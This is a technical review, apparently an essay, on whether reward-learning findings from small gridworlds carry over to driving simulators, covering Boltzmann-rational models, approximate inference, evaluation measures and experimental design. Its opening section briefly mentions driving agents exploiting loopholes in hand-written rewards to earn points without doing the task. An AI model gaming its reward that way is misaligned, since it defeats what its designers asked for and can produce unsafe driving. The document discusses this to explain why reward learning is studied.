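# Do small gridworld findings on reward learning replicate in driving simulators?

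## Reward learning, gridworlds and driving simulators

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour or judgements. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions, which an agent can then use to plan or train. Reward learning addresses a practical difficulty in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error against a numerical score that somebody has to write first. For a car, this means deciding how much a second of delay is worth against a metre of distance to the next car. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes how hand-written scores for driving go wrong when the designer leaves something out or the agent finds a loophole that earns points without doing the task.

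Many findings about reward learning come from gridworlds, small maps of cells in which an agent moves step by step. Driving simulators add speed, steering and traffic. There appears to be no dedicated study of whether these findings hold in driving simulators, so the evidence comes from papers that ran experiments in both settings, and from separate gridworld and driving papers that test the same claim. Papers that ran both are stronger evidence, because the same team chose the model of the human and the measure of success in each setting.

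### The decision problem

Gridworlds and driving simulators share one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule p(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to every action in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following one. The optimal policy, in the definition that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, share with most of the field, maximises the expected value of

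r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, while at γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.1%. Zhu and Zhao (2021) note in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* that lower values encourage more myopic behaviour. For example, a driving agent with a low γ might accelerate into a gap that closes three seconds later.

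Most of the experiments at issue assume a reward that is linear in features:

r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + … + θₙfₙ(s, a)

The researcher fixes the features f, and the learner has to find the weights θ. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses a typical set of seven features for driving, so learning a driver's reward means learning seven weights. The features are closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, alignment of the car with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right lane, and a penalty for reversing.

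A linear reward function cannot express a preference that its features leave out, whatever the weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) adds a feature computed by a small neural network, because the usual hand-written driving features may be unable to distinguish driving styles. Other work drops the linear form and trains a neural network as the whole reward function.

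### From a person's choice to a reward

A demonstration is a trajectory the person produces to show good behaviour. In a comparison, the person chooses the better of two trajectories. An emergency stop is the moment when the person halts a trajectory.

One formula covers all of them. It treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are exponentially more likely but never certain:

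P(c | θ, β) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, R(c) is its total reward under the weights θ, and the sum runs over every available option c′. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the chance of an error approaches zero as β grows.

The set of options changes with the type of feedback, an idea called reward-rational choice. A comparison has two options. For an emergency stop, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, count every possible stopping time as an option and score it by the reward collected up to that point. For a demonstration, they apply the formula to one action at a time, replace R with the long-run value of that action, and multiply the probabilities along the trajectory. They go step by step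 because, in a world with some randomness, a person reacts to what happens and cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance.

Inference runs the formula backwards. Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate rewards and a prior probability P(θ) for each. After the person chooses c, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ)·P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′)·P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all candidates θ′ on the list.

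A small case shows the arithmetic. There are two candidate rewards. Under reward A the first of two trajectories scores 2 and the second scores 1; under reward B the scores are 1 and 2. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and takes β to be 1. The person picks the first trajectory. If A is the true reward, the probability of that pick is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.731. If B is true, it is e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.269. The belief in A becomes

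0.731 × 0.5 / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731

A second answer favouring the first trajectory would raise it to 0.881, and one favouring the other trajectory would bring it back to 0.5.

The size of the update depends heavily on β. The same single answer moves the belief in A from 0.5 to only 0.525 when β = 0.1, but to 0.99995 when β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues point out that many researchers nonetheless leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at a convenient value for every kind of feedback.

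The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Ghosal and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their gridworld by restricting their candidates to weight vectors of length one. Features in a driving simulator have different units, so anyone who reuses a gridworld value of β there has to set the scale again.

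### Why small grids permit exact answers

When there are few states and few candidate rewards, exact methods can easily work out what a person with a given reward would do and update the belief about which reward the person has.

The standard method for the planning step is value iteration. It starts from any guess V(s) at the value of each state and repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

V(s) ← maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) }

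Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to the same answer from any starting guess. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum. Rawat and Rust estimate the number of operations in a sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 2,500 for a grid of 25 cells and four moves. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 690 sweeps, so the computation takes fewer than two million operations for each candidate reward. Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a 2015 laptop.

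*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a typical grid, five cells by five, with ice, holes and two reward cells. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to an adjacent direction. Falling into a hole loses 10 points, and each reward cell gives between 0 and 4 points, so there are 25 candidate rewards. In practice, exact inference means enumerating these candidates. The program solves the grid once for each, stopping when no value changes by more than 0.001, and then applies Bayes' rule to the full list. Ghosal and colleagues use a larger grid, ten by ten, in which every cell has one of four colours and the reward assigns a number to each colour. They cover the possible rewards with 1,000 points and enumerate those.

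An exact update rules out errors from a planner that stopped early or a sampler that missed the right region. If the learner still ends up with the wrong reward, either the person's behaviour revealed too little or the learner's model of the person is wrong. Chan and colleagues chose the exact update for this reason. They also simulate the person. A researcher can make a simulated person short-sighted but otherwise rational, and can check the learned reward against the true one, neither of which is possible with a volunteer.

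Even in a gridworld, the posterior is exact only for the listed candidate rewards, so the guarantee does not cover a true reward that falls between two of them. Some quantities also still take a lot of computation. For example, Ghosal and colleagues estimate how informative a demonstration would be from a small sample, because there are too many possible demonstrations to enumerate.

The method doesn't work for cars because their states are continuous. A car with a position in two dimensions, a heading and a speed has four state variables, and a table with 100 values for each has 100 million rows. A second car that moves independently squares that number. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, and better programming does not remove it in general. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the worst-case computation needed to solve such a problem to within an error ε grows at least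 as fast as 1/((1 − γ)ε) raised to the power 2d + k, for d continuous state variables and k continuous controls. For one car with steering and acceleration, the exponent is ten. Driving experiments of this kind therefore rely on approximate planners and samplers, whose errors are another possible cause of a surprising result.

### The simulators in use

Reward learning researchers use the term "driving simulator" loosely, and some of the environments they call driving simulators are gridworlds made to look like roads.

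The oldest driving simulators are three-lane games with discrete moves. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the one that Abbeel and Ng used in 2004. Three of the car's five actions steered it into one of the lanes, and the other two took it off the road to the left or right. A later highway game by Levine, Popović and Koltun also has three lanes, and all the traffic moves at one speed. In the version that *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses, the true reward favours driving as fast as possible, except within two car lengths of a police vehicle, where the car should not exceed twice the speed of the traffic. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a simulator in which the car can go left, straight or right. Its nine types of lane range from an almost empty highway to stretches with stones,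 grass or pedestrians.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) shows most clearly how close these driving games are to gridworlds. Its simulation has 1,531 states, made up of a starting state and every combination of 17 horizontal positions for the agent's car, three speeds, and three lanes and ten positions for one other car. Value iteration solves it easily. A finding that replicates from a coloured grid to a game like this holds under different features and a different layout, but the computation is still exact.

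Ghosal and colleagues also built a car simulator with a three-lane road and other vehicles. Its reward has one indicator for a crash and one for each lane, so it again has four weights. Their description doesn't include the action set or equations of motion, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose their own.

The point-mass car is a larger step away from the grid. It comes from work by Sadigh and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, and several later papers on reward learning reuse it. The state consists of the position x and y, the heading h and the speed v. The controls are steering u₁ and acceleration u₂, both continuous. Chan and colleagues give the equations of motion as

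dx/dt = v cos h
dy/dt = v sin h
dh/dt = v·u₁
dv/dt = u₂ − αv

where α is a friction coefficient. The car turns in proportion to its speed, so a stationary car cannot turn at all, and under constant acceleration the speed levels off at u₂/α. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second. The model has no tyres, no mass distribution and no skidding.

The reward in this simulator is usually linear. Chan and colleagues study a merge into the right lane between two cars moving at a constant speed of 0.8. The driver's target speed is 1.2, and the features measure the squared deviation from that speed, the squared distances to the lane centres, and closeness to a collision.

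Papers differ in how they reduce the space of possible trajectories. In its Driver environment, *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses 50-step episodes and holds each of five actions for ten steps, so ten numbers describe everything the car does. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* shows a person two animations of the same scene, in which a red car moves from the right lane to the middle. The person picks the trajectory that a blue car should follow.

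Highway-env, a traffic simulator that Leurent released in 2018, falls between the lane games and the point-mass car and includes highway, merging, roundabout and intersection tasks. Its states are continuous, but reward-learning papers mostly use it with a short list of actions. For example, *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) allows nine actions and describes the state with 24 numbers, which give the positions and velocities of the agent's car and its five nearest neighbours. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses the merging, highway and roundabout tasks and trains a six-layer neural network as the reward function. Koev's thesis is one of the few works to cover both gridworlds and a driving simulator. It tests one method on two gridworlds with exactly known optimal policies and then on the highway-env intersection.

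*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses a similar set-up, a crowded highway with five commands: shift left, shift right, slower, faster and idle. Its simulated expert is a neural network trained on the true reward. In a gridworld, the researcher sets exactly how rational the simulated person is, but a trained network makes errors of unknown size and kind, and a reward learner cannot easily distinguish them from preferences.

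### Newer simulators

Driving simulators have become much faster and more realistic since the point-mass car, but reward-learning research has been slow to adopt them. The clearest exception is *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which learns rewards from preferences in Gran Turismo 7, a commercial racing game with realistic car dynamics, to produce fast, aggressive or timid driving. It derives the preferences from measured indicators of behaviour and adjusts only the relevant reward weights.

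MetaDrive can generate unlimited road maps and offers continuous control. *MetaDrive* (2021) benchmarks learning algorithms on a hand-written reward. People have since taught agents in the simulator by taking over the controls. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) does this in MetaDrive, the CARLA simulator and the game GTA V, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns such takeovers into preference data. Both are close to reward learning, but they aim for a good driving policy rather than a reward function that could be compared with a true one.

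The gap is wider for the fastest simulators. Waymo's *Waymax* replays recorded traffic scenes on hardware accelerators, and *V-Max* (2025) extends it for reinforcement learning with ready-made reward functions. *GPUDrive* runs more than a million simulation steps a second, and Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0* succeeds it; both train policies on simple hand-written rewards. As of December 2026, there appears to be no reward-learning study in any of these four simulators. Nothing technical prevents one, since GPUDrive users can already write their own reward functions.

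### The findings to check

Four families of gridworld findings are candidates for a repeat on the road.

- **Models of the human:** how a driver's biases, such as myopia, affect what the learner can infer, and what it costs the learner to assume the wrong ones.
- **Feedback types:** whether demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops or other forms of feedback teach the learner most, and under what conditions.
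- **Query selection:** whether a learner that chooses its questions needs fewer answers than one that asks at random.
- **Identifiability:** whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward, up to changes that make no difference to behaviour.

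## Turning an exact gridworld experiment into a driving experiment

Testing a gridworld finding on a continuous road requires approximations in place of the exact planner, the exact update and the complete list of trajectories. Any of these approximations can create an effect or hide one, so it is best to decide what would count as a successful replication before choosing them.

### Stating the finding and the verdicts in advance

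A finding is easiest to replicate when it gives the direction and size of the difference between two conditions on one measure. For example, "assuming β = 1 when the person's β is 0.1 adds 0.3 to regret" (the numbers are invented) specifies the conditions to recreate and the effect to look for, whereas "biased people make reward learning hard" leaves little to check.

Effect sizes in the two settings are comparable only after dividing log loss by its starting value, because raw log loss depends on how many candidate rewards the experimenter lists. A learner that considers N candidates equally likely starts with a log loss of ln N, which is 3.22 for the 25 rewards in the gridworld of Chan and colleagues and 1.39 for the four in their driving test. A drop of 1 therefore removes 31% of the initial uncertainty in the gridworld and 72% in the driving test.

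Let D be the effect on the road divided by the effect in the gridworld, both on such a common scale, so that D = 1 means an effect of equal size. Given a 95% confidence interval centred on the estimate of D, four verdicts cover every outcome:

- Survived: the estimate is at least 0.5 and the interval excludes 0.
- Reversed: the whole interval lies below 0.
- Untested: the interval contains both 0 and 1, so the data fit no effect and the full effect equally well.
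- Shrunk: any other result, including an effect that has shrunk to nothing.

Under this rule, an estimate of 0.8 ± 0.3 means the finding survived, 0.3 ± 0.2 means it shrank, and 0.6 ± 0.9 means it remains untested. The threshold of one half is a convention, and a stricter one would also work, but it has to be set before the driving runs begin. Otherwise almost any positive estimate can be called a replication. Chan and colleagues describe their driving result as a replication but don't say what size of effect would have counted as a failure.

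The right verdict can be "untested" even when the interval is narrow. It applies when the simulated driver's bias never changes what the car does, because the experiment then hasn't tested a biased driver. It also applies when both learners already recover the reward almost perfectly, because no difference between them could appear.

### Replacing the planner

On a continuous road, experimenters replace value iteration with model predictive control, local trajectory optimisation or reinforcement learning.

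Under model predictive control, the car plans the actions that maximise reward over a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. A fixed planning horizon is a form of myopia, so the perfectly rational person of the gridworld has no exact counterpart. The nearest substitute is a driver with the longest horizon the computer can handle, so an experiment meant to compare a myopic driver with a rational one may instead compare two degrees of myopia. One safeguard is to lengthen the "rational" driver's horizon until the trajectory stops changing.

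Local trajectory optimisation treats all the controls in a trajectory as one vector and improves them step by step from a starting guess. It stops when no small change helps, even if a quite different trajectory would be better. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) gives the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route.

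They also tested how locally optimal demonstrations affect reward learning. In a navigation task with continuous steps on a plane, they produced two sets of demonstrations for the same true reward. They made the first by solving a discretised version of the task with value iteration and refining the result, and the second by optimising from random starting guesses. A standard learning method that assumes globally optimal demonstrations failed to reach the correct behaviour from the second, locally optimal set, however many examples it had. Changing the demonstrator's planner was therefore enough to make the learner fail. In a driving experiment, the same failure could easily be mistaken for an effect of the driving environment. Running the optimiser from many starting guesses and keeping the best trajectory reduces this risk.

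Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, and some rewards are harder to train on than others. If one condition uses the harder rewards, its simulated drivers will perform worse for reasons unrelated to the finding. With any planner, the experimenter should check how far the planner's return falls below that of the best known trajectory for each reward, and whether that gap is small compared with the effect being tested.

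### Replacing the list of rewards

With seven driving features and ten possible values per weight, there are ten million candidate rewards, and each needs its own plan. Sampling avoids evaluating them all by visiting candidates roughly in proportion to their probability, but a sampler that starts near one good explanation can miss another.

The update also needs the probability of the demonstration under each candidate reward. A deterministic planner produces a single trajectory, so a demonstration that differs from it by a millimetre has probability zero. The experimenter has to spread the probability over nearby trajectories, as Chan and colleagues did with a normal distribution around the features of the best trajectory. A narrower distribution makes the learner more confident on the same data, so the log loss depends partly on the width the experimenter chose.

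Many driving papers skip the full set of probabilities and look for the single most likely reward. The usual model is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states as

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ·f(τ)) dτ

where f(τ) is the vector of features summed along the trajectory τ. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with whole trajectories as the options and β absorbed into the weights. The difficulty lies in Z, the partition function, which adds up every possible trajectory. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the main computational challenge of the approach. For a car with two controls and 50 time steps, the integral has 100 dimensions.

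### Continuous inverse optimal control

Levine and Koltun avoid the integral with a second-order Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over trajectories with a Gaussian around the demonstration. Let u be the vector of all d control values in the demonstration, and r(u) the total reward of the trajectory that they produce. The model is

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

where ũ runs over every possible sequence of controls. Now write δ = ũ − u for the departure from the demonstration, g for the gradient of r at u (its first derivatives) and H for the Hessian (its second derivatives). The Taylor expansion to second order is

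r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Substituting this into the integral puts exp(r(u)) in both numerator and denominator, where it cancels:

P(u) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ) dδ

Near a peak the reward curves downwards in every direction, so the matrix A = −H is positive definite. Completing the square gives

gᵀδ − ½ δᵀAδ = ½ gᵀA⁻¹g − ½ (δ − A⁻¹g)ᵀA(δ − A⁻¹g)

The first term on the right does not depend on δ and comes out of the integral. What remains is a Gaussian integral, which equals (2π)^(d/2) / √|A|. Taking logarithms,

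log P(u) ≈ −½ gᵀA⁻¹g + ½ log|A| − (d/2) log 2π

The learner searches for the weights θ that maximise this expression. The first term penalises rewards under which small changes to the controls would have improved the trajectory. The second favours rewards that peak sharply at the demonstration. The paper's final formula, which an implementer might copy, has |H| where the derivation requires |−H|.

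Suppose the approximation is applied to a single control u, with reward −θ(u − c)², a penalty for missing a target c. Then g = −2θ(u − c) and A = 2θ, and the best weight is θ = 1/(2(u − c)²). A driver who misses the target by 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one who misses by 0.1 gets a weight of 50. The size of the weights therefore reflects the driver's precision as well as the driver's preferences. A perfect driver has no finite best weight, so a simulated driver who optimises perfectly can make the estimate fail unless the experimenter fixes the scale.

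The search can also fail at the start. If the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward under the first guess at the weights, |A| may not be positive, which would leave the logarithm undefined. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that keeps A positive definite, then gradually reduce that feature's weight to zero. Chan and colleagues set β to 10,000 because their simulated drivers were locally optimal. They started the search at the true weights, which a real learner would not know.

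Unlike an exact gridworld method, continuous inverse optimal control needs features with useful derivatives, which a crash or lane indicator lacks. It also assumes deterministic motion, so an icy grid in which moves sometimes slip has no direct equivalent. And it compares a demonstration only with small variations of itself, whereas an exact gridworld update compares the chosen route with every other route. If people in the gridworld revealed their rewards through their choice of route, the method could therefore miss the effect even when drivers show it. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods that assume global optimality can learn more from each example when that assumption holds.

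Theory does not yet guarantee that results from exact gridworld experiments carry over to driving. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) proves that, with enough samples, its algorithm very probably finds a reward that makes the observed policy optimal. However, that reward need not be the person's own. The proof covers continuous states but only a finite set of actions, and it assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly. The experiments use randomly generated polynomial dynamics rather than cars.

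### Replacing the set of all trajectories

Another way to handle Z is to replace the integral with a sum over a limited set of trajectories, but the choice of set then affects the learned reward. Suppose a person chooses a trajectory with reward 2 over one with reward 1, and β = 1. The model gives this choice a probability of 0.73. Adding three near-copies of the worse trajectory to the set lowers the probability to e² / (e² + 4e) = 0.40, although neither the person nor the reward has changed.

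Importance sampling corrects for such crowding by dividing each term in the sum by the probability of drawing that trajectory, so four near-copies together count about as much as one. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes its samples from the current control policy. The correction works poorly if the sampler rarely produces the trajectories that matter most. If the set omits the demonstration, the resulting "probability" can also exceed one. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) includes the demonstration in the sum and adjusts the weight of each other trajectory.

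Some methods replace the sampler with an optimiser. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) learn driving costs by comparing generated trajectories with demonstrated ones, and offer optimisation as a convenient approximation to sampling. Optimisation is faster, but it returns a best trajectory rather than the spread of choices that the model predicts.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed set of possible manoeuvres to model real drivers. Their data record the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second during fifteen minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They assume that a driver considers a few manoeuvres, anticipates the results, and picks one with Boltzmann probabilities.

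For each scene, the program generates about 30 five-second candidate trajectories. It combines target speeds from 5 m/s below to 5 m/s above the current speed with up to three target lanes, and connects the start to each target with polynomials. The sideways motion must meet six conditions (position, speed and acceleration at each end), so it needs a fifth-degree polynomial. The motion along the road has no fixed end position, so a fourth-degree polynomial is enough. Other cars follow their recorded paths until the simulated car comes too close, and then a standard car-following model makes them brake.

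The reward has eight features, covering speed, comfort, risk, crashes and the braking the driver imposes on others. The researchers fixed the crash weight at −10 and learned the rest. Each training step changes the learned weights by the difference between the human's features and the average features of the candidates, with each candidate counted in proportion to its current probability.

Huang and colleagues selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and divided each vehicle's record into 50 scenes. They learned a separate reward for each driver from 35 scenes and tested it on the other 15. They measured error as the distance from the human's final position to the nearest end point among the three most probable candidates. The average error was 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with one reward for all drivers. A combination of standard car-following and lane-changing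 rules had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave an error of 4.99 metres.

These differences probably overstate the benefit of the learned rewards. The reward models had three attempts at each end point, and the baselines had only one. The scenes also overlap, because each vehicle spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the road but its 50 five-second scenes add up to 250 seconds. A random split therefore puts some of the same moments into both training and test. The shared reward was learned from 150 trajectories of 20 vehicles, so it benefited much less from the overlap, and this may explain part of the gap between personal and shared rewards.

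In one check, the researchers made the other cars follow their recorded paths without reacting. The training error of the personal rewards fell from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but their test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15. The test error of the shared reward rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They suggest that when other cars never yield, plausible lane changes end in crashes, which distorts the sum over candidates. The behaviour of the surrounding traffic is therefore part of the inference method, and two simulators with different traffic may produce different learned rewards from the same demonstrations.

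Huang and colleagues doubt whether their rewards would work outside the task of scoring candidates. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) partly address this doubt by using the same kind of polynomial set to infer rewards for aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, then training policies on those rewards. In a generalisation test, the cars reached their goals 91% of the time, crashed 7% of the time and left the road 2% of the time. Training on such rewards can evidently produce a policy that mostly works. But the test doesn't show how close the inferred rewards are to the drivers' own, and a crash could come from the reward or from the training.

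Planners that generate their own candidate trajectories add a further complication, because both the demonstration and the alternatives depend on the reward in use at the time. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) learned 12 reward weights for a Volkswagen planner from recorded human drives without other traffic. The planner produces about 4,000 possible trajectories in each planning cycle and discards redundant ones that score badly under its current reward. The remaining trajectory closest to the human's serves as the demonstration. With random starting weights, learning brought the planner's best trajectory 73% closer to the human's on straight test segments and 43% closer on curves. But even before any learning, starting from an expert's weights instead of random ones brought the demonstrations 7% closer to the human's path. In a replication, every condition should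 therefore use the same saved set of candidates.

### Choosing a measure

Gridworld and driving papers often report different measures of success. In the table below, θ* stands for the true weights and θ̂ for the learned ones, and R(θ) is the true reward that an agent earns by behaving optimally for weights θ.

| Measure | Definition | Best value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log P(θ* given the data) | 0 | Whether the other candidates lead to the same driving |
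| Parameter error | ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² | 0 | Which errors change behaviour |
| Cosine similarity | θ̂·θ* / (‖θ̂‖ ‖θ*‖) | 1 | The scale of the weights, and which errors change behaviour |
| Normalised regret | 1 − (R(θ̂) − R_random) / (R(θ*) − R_random) | 0 | Errors that make no difference on the roads in the test |
| Normalised return | (R(θ̂) − R_straight) / (R(θ*) − R_straight) | 1 | Errors that make no difference on the roads in the test |

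In their gridworld, Ghosal and colleagues measure regret against R_random, the reward of a random policy. Chan and colleagues use normalised return for driving, where zero is the return of a car that goes straight at constant speed. The two formulas differ only in the baseline and the direction of the scale, but a random policy usually does much worse than driving straight, so a regret of 0.1 and a normalised return of 0.9 are not the same level of performance.

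Ghosal and colleagues found that when the learner underestimated β, its parameter error rose above that of a learner with the correct β, but its regret stayed about the same. They attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging can also increase parameter error without increasing regret. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and a cautious learner splits its belief equally between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The average is (0.8, 0), which has a parameter error of 0.04. It points in the same direction as the true weights, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the regret is zero. An experimenter who measured regret in the gridworld and parameter error in the driving experiment could therefore report a failed replication even if the effect was the same in both.

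A learned reward can also have a cosine similarity near 1 with the true reward and still produce bad driving, because a small error in a weight has a large effect when the feature takes large values. Suppose the true weights are 1 for progress and −0.05 for closeness to other cars, and the learned weights are 1 and 0. The cosine similarity is 0.999. One trajectory has progress of 3 and total closeness of 100, and another has progress of 2 and no closeness. The learned reward ranks the first higher, 3 to 2, but their true rewards are −2 and 2.

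Log loss measures the learner's whole belief about the reward. If two candidate rewards produce identical driving, demonstrations cannot separate them and the log loss stays high, even though choosing the wrong one would not change how the car drives. In Chan and colleagues' merging test, a driver with a three-step horizon gave the best log loss and cosine similarity, but a five-step horizon gave the best return. It is safest to repeat the gridworld paper's own measure in the driving experiment and add at least one measure of behaviour.

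None of the five measures can be computed for recorded human driving, because nobody knows the driver's true weights. Levine and Koltun, who used human demonstrations in a continuous driving simulator, compared driving statistics instead. For an aggressive driver, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with the human's 158.2 km/h. For a tailgater, the averages were 97.5 and 115.3 km/h. Rosbach and colleagues report an "expected value difference" between the planner's trajectories and the demonstrations, which fell by more than 60% in training. This measure resembles regret, but they score both sets of trajectories with the learned reward, so a reward with every weight at zero would get a perfect score.

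### Counting independent cases

A finding about reward learning should hold across roads and rewards, so the sample size should be based on how many different roads and rewards were tested. Rerunning a scenario with a new random seed only shows how much the algorithm's results vary on that scenario.

Suppose an effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between seeds within a scenario with a standard deviation of 0.1. With S scenarios and K seeds for each, the standard error of the average effect is

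√(0.2²/S + 0.1²/(S·K))

Twenty scenarios with one seed each give a standard error of 0.05. One scenario with 20 seeds takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 0.20. Treating those 20 runs as independent cases would understate the standard error as 0.02, and almost any effect could then appear significant.

The number of independent cases in published experiments also needs checking. Ghosal and colleagues compute their simulation error bars over ten reward functions and two seeds, which amounts to ten independent cases rather than 20. Their user study has 35 trials but only seven people. Huang and colleagues have enough drivers to compare them, at 100, but all of them used the same stretch of road. Chan and colleagues' driving test varies only the weight on speed, in one merging scene.

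Both conditions should face the same scenarios, rewards and starting positions, so that the experimenter can compute the effect within each pair of runs and then average across pairs. This pairing makes better use of a limited number of runs. The rewards should vary in several weights at once, because a result that holds for every weight on speed may fail for a driver who cares mostly about distance.

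### Changing one thing at a time

If an experimenter moves directly from an exact gridworld to a continuous simulator and the effect disappears, too many changes could explain why. Moving in smaller steps can separate these explanations, as long as the comparison, the measure and the criteria for each verdict stay the same throughout.

1. **Exact gridworld.** The experimenter first reproduces the original result with the original method, and then draws new maps and new rewards. If the effect is already weaker here, the finding depends on details of the first gridworld, and there is little point in blaming the road later.

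2. **Gridworld with the approximate method.** The map stays the same, and the experimenter introduces the new planner, the new inference method and the limited set of trajectories one by one. Because the exact answer is available, any change must come from the approximation. Continuous inverse optimal control cannot run on discrete moves, so it needs a small continuous task instead, such as Levine and Koltun's navigation plane, which value iteration can still solve on a fine grid.

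3. **Discretised road.** The exact method returns, but the map becomes a small driving game, such as the 1,531-state simulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*. A change at this step points to the features, the layout or the traffic. For instance, a road may offer fewer distinct routes than a grid, so that people with different rewards behave alike.

4. **Continuous road.** The features and traffic stay as they were, while speed and steering become continuous and the approximate method takes over. If the effect survived both earlier changes and fails now, the likely causes are the continuous motion itself or an approximation that worked on a small map and fails on a larger problem. Making the discretised road gradually finer, for as long as exact planning remains possible, helps to tell them apart: an effect that fades under exact planning does not come from the approximation.

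5. **Real people.** Human drivers replace the simulated ones in the same simulator. A change here points to the model of the human.

The last step is easier to interpret if participants receive a reward to follow. In Ghosal and colleagues' gridworld study, people saw on screen how many points each colour was worth, and steered at six moves a second. A driving version could likewise show points for speed, lane and distance. The true weights would still be known, so every measure in the table would remain available. Recorded traffic can then be used to test whether the result also holds when drivers follow their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues caution that this design assumes people can adopt a reward that someone else gives them. A difference between simulated and real drivers could therefore also mean that participants kept some of their own preferences, such as a dislike of near misses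 that the points did not penalise.

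## Checking whether a biased driver reveals more than a rational one

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more to a reward learner than a perfectly rational one, as long as the learner knows the bias. They showed this with exact inference in small random decision problems and in their icy gridworld, then tested it in a merging scenario using the point-mass car. The driving test is the best evidence available, but its main result seems to depend on a single manoeuvre.

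### Building a bias into the planner

Chan and colleagues treat a person as a planner, a function that takes the reward weights θ and returns a policy. They call a planner irrational if its policy earns less than the best possible policy for at least one θ. They build irrational planners by altering one part of the Bellman update at a time, with a parameter that sets the strength of each bias. In their setup, the reward r(s, a, s′) can also depend on the next state.

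One model of myopia lowers γ below the environment's own discount factor. The other stops after h updates, so the person plans only for rewards within the next h steps, or only for the next reward when h = 1.

An optimistic person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The planner replaces each transition probability with

p_ω(s′|s, a) ∝ p(s′|s, a) · exp(ω { r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) })

and a negative ω produces a pessimist. Suppose a move leads to an outcome worth 1 with probability 0.2 and to an outcome worth 0 otherwise. At ω = 3.16, the person plans as if the good outcome had a probability of 0.85.

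Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum over actions with a weighted average. If xₐ is the value of action a, then

maxₐ xₐ becomes Σ xₐ exp(βxₐ) / Σ exp(βxₐ)

and the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational. The average is lower than the maximum, so the person's plans allow for their own future mistakes.

Four more biases complete the set of eight:

- **Illusion of control** raises every transition probability to the power n and rescales. A large n makes the world look deterministic, and an n near 0 makes all possible outcomes look equally likely.
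- **Prospect bias** replaces rewards with their logarithms and gives losses a different weight from gains.
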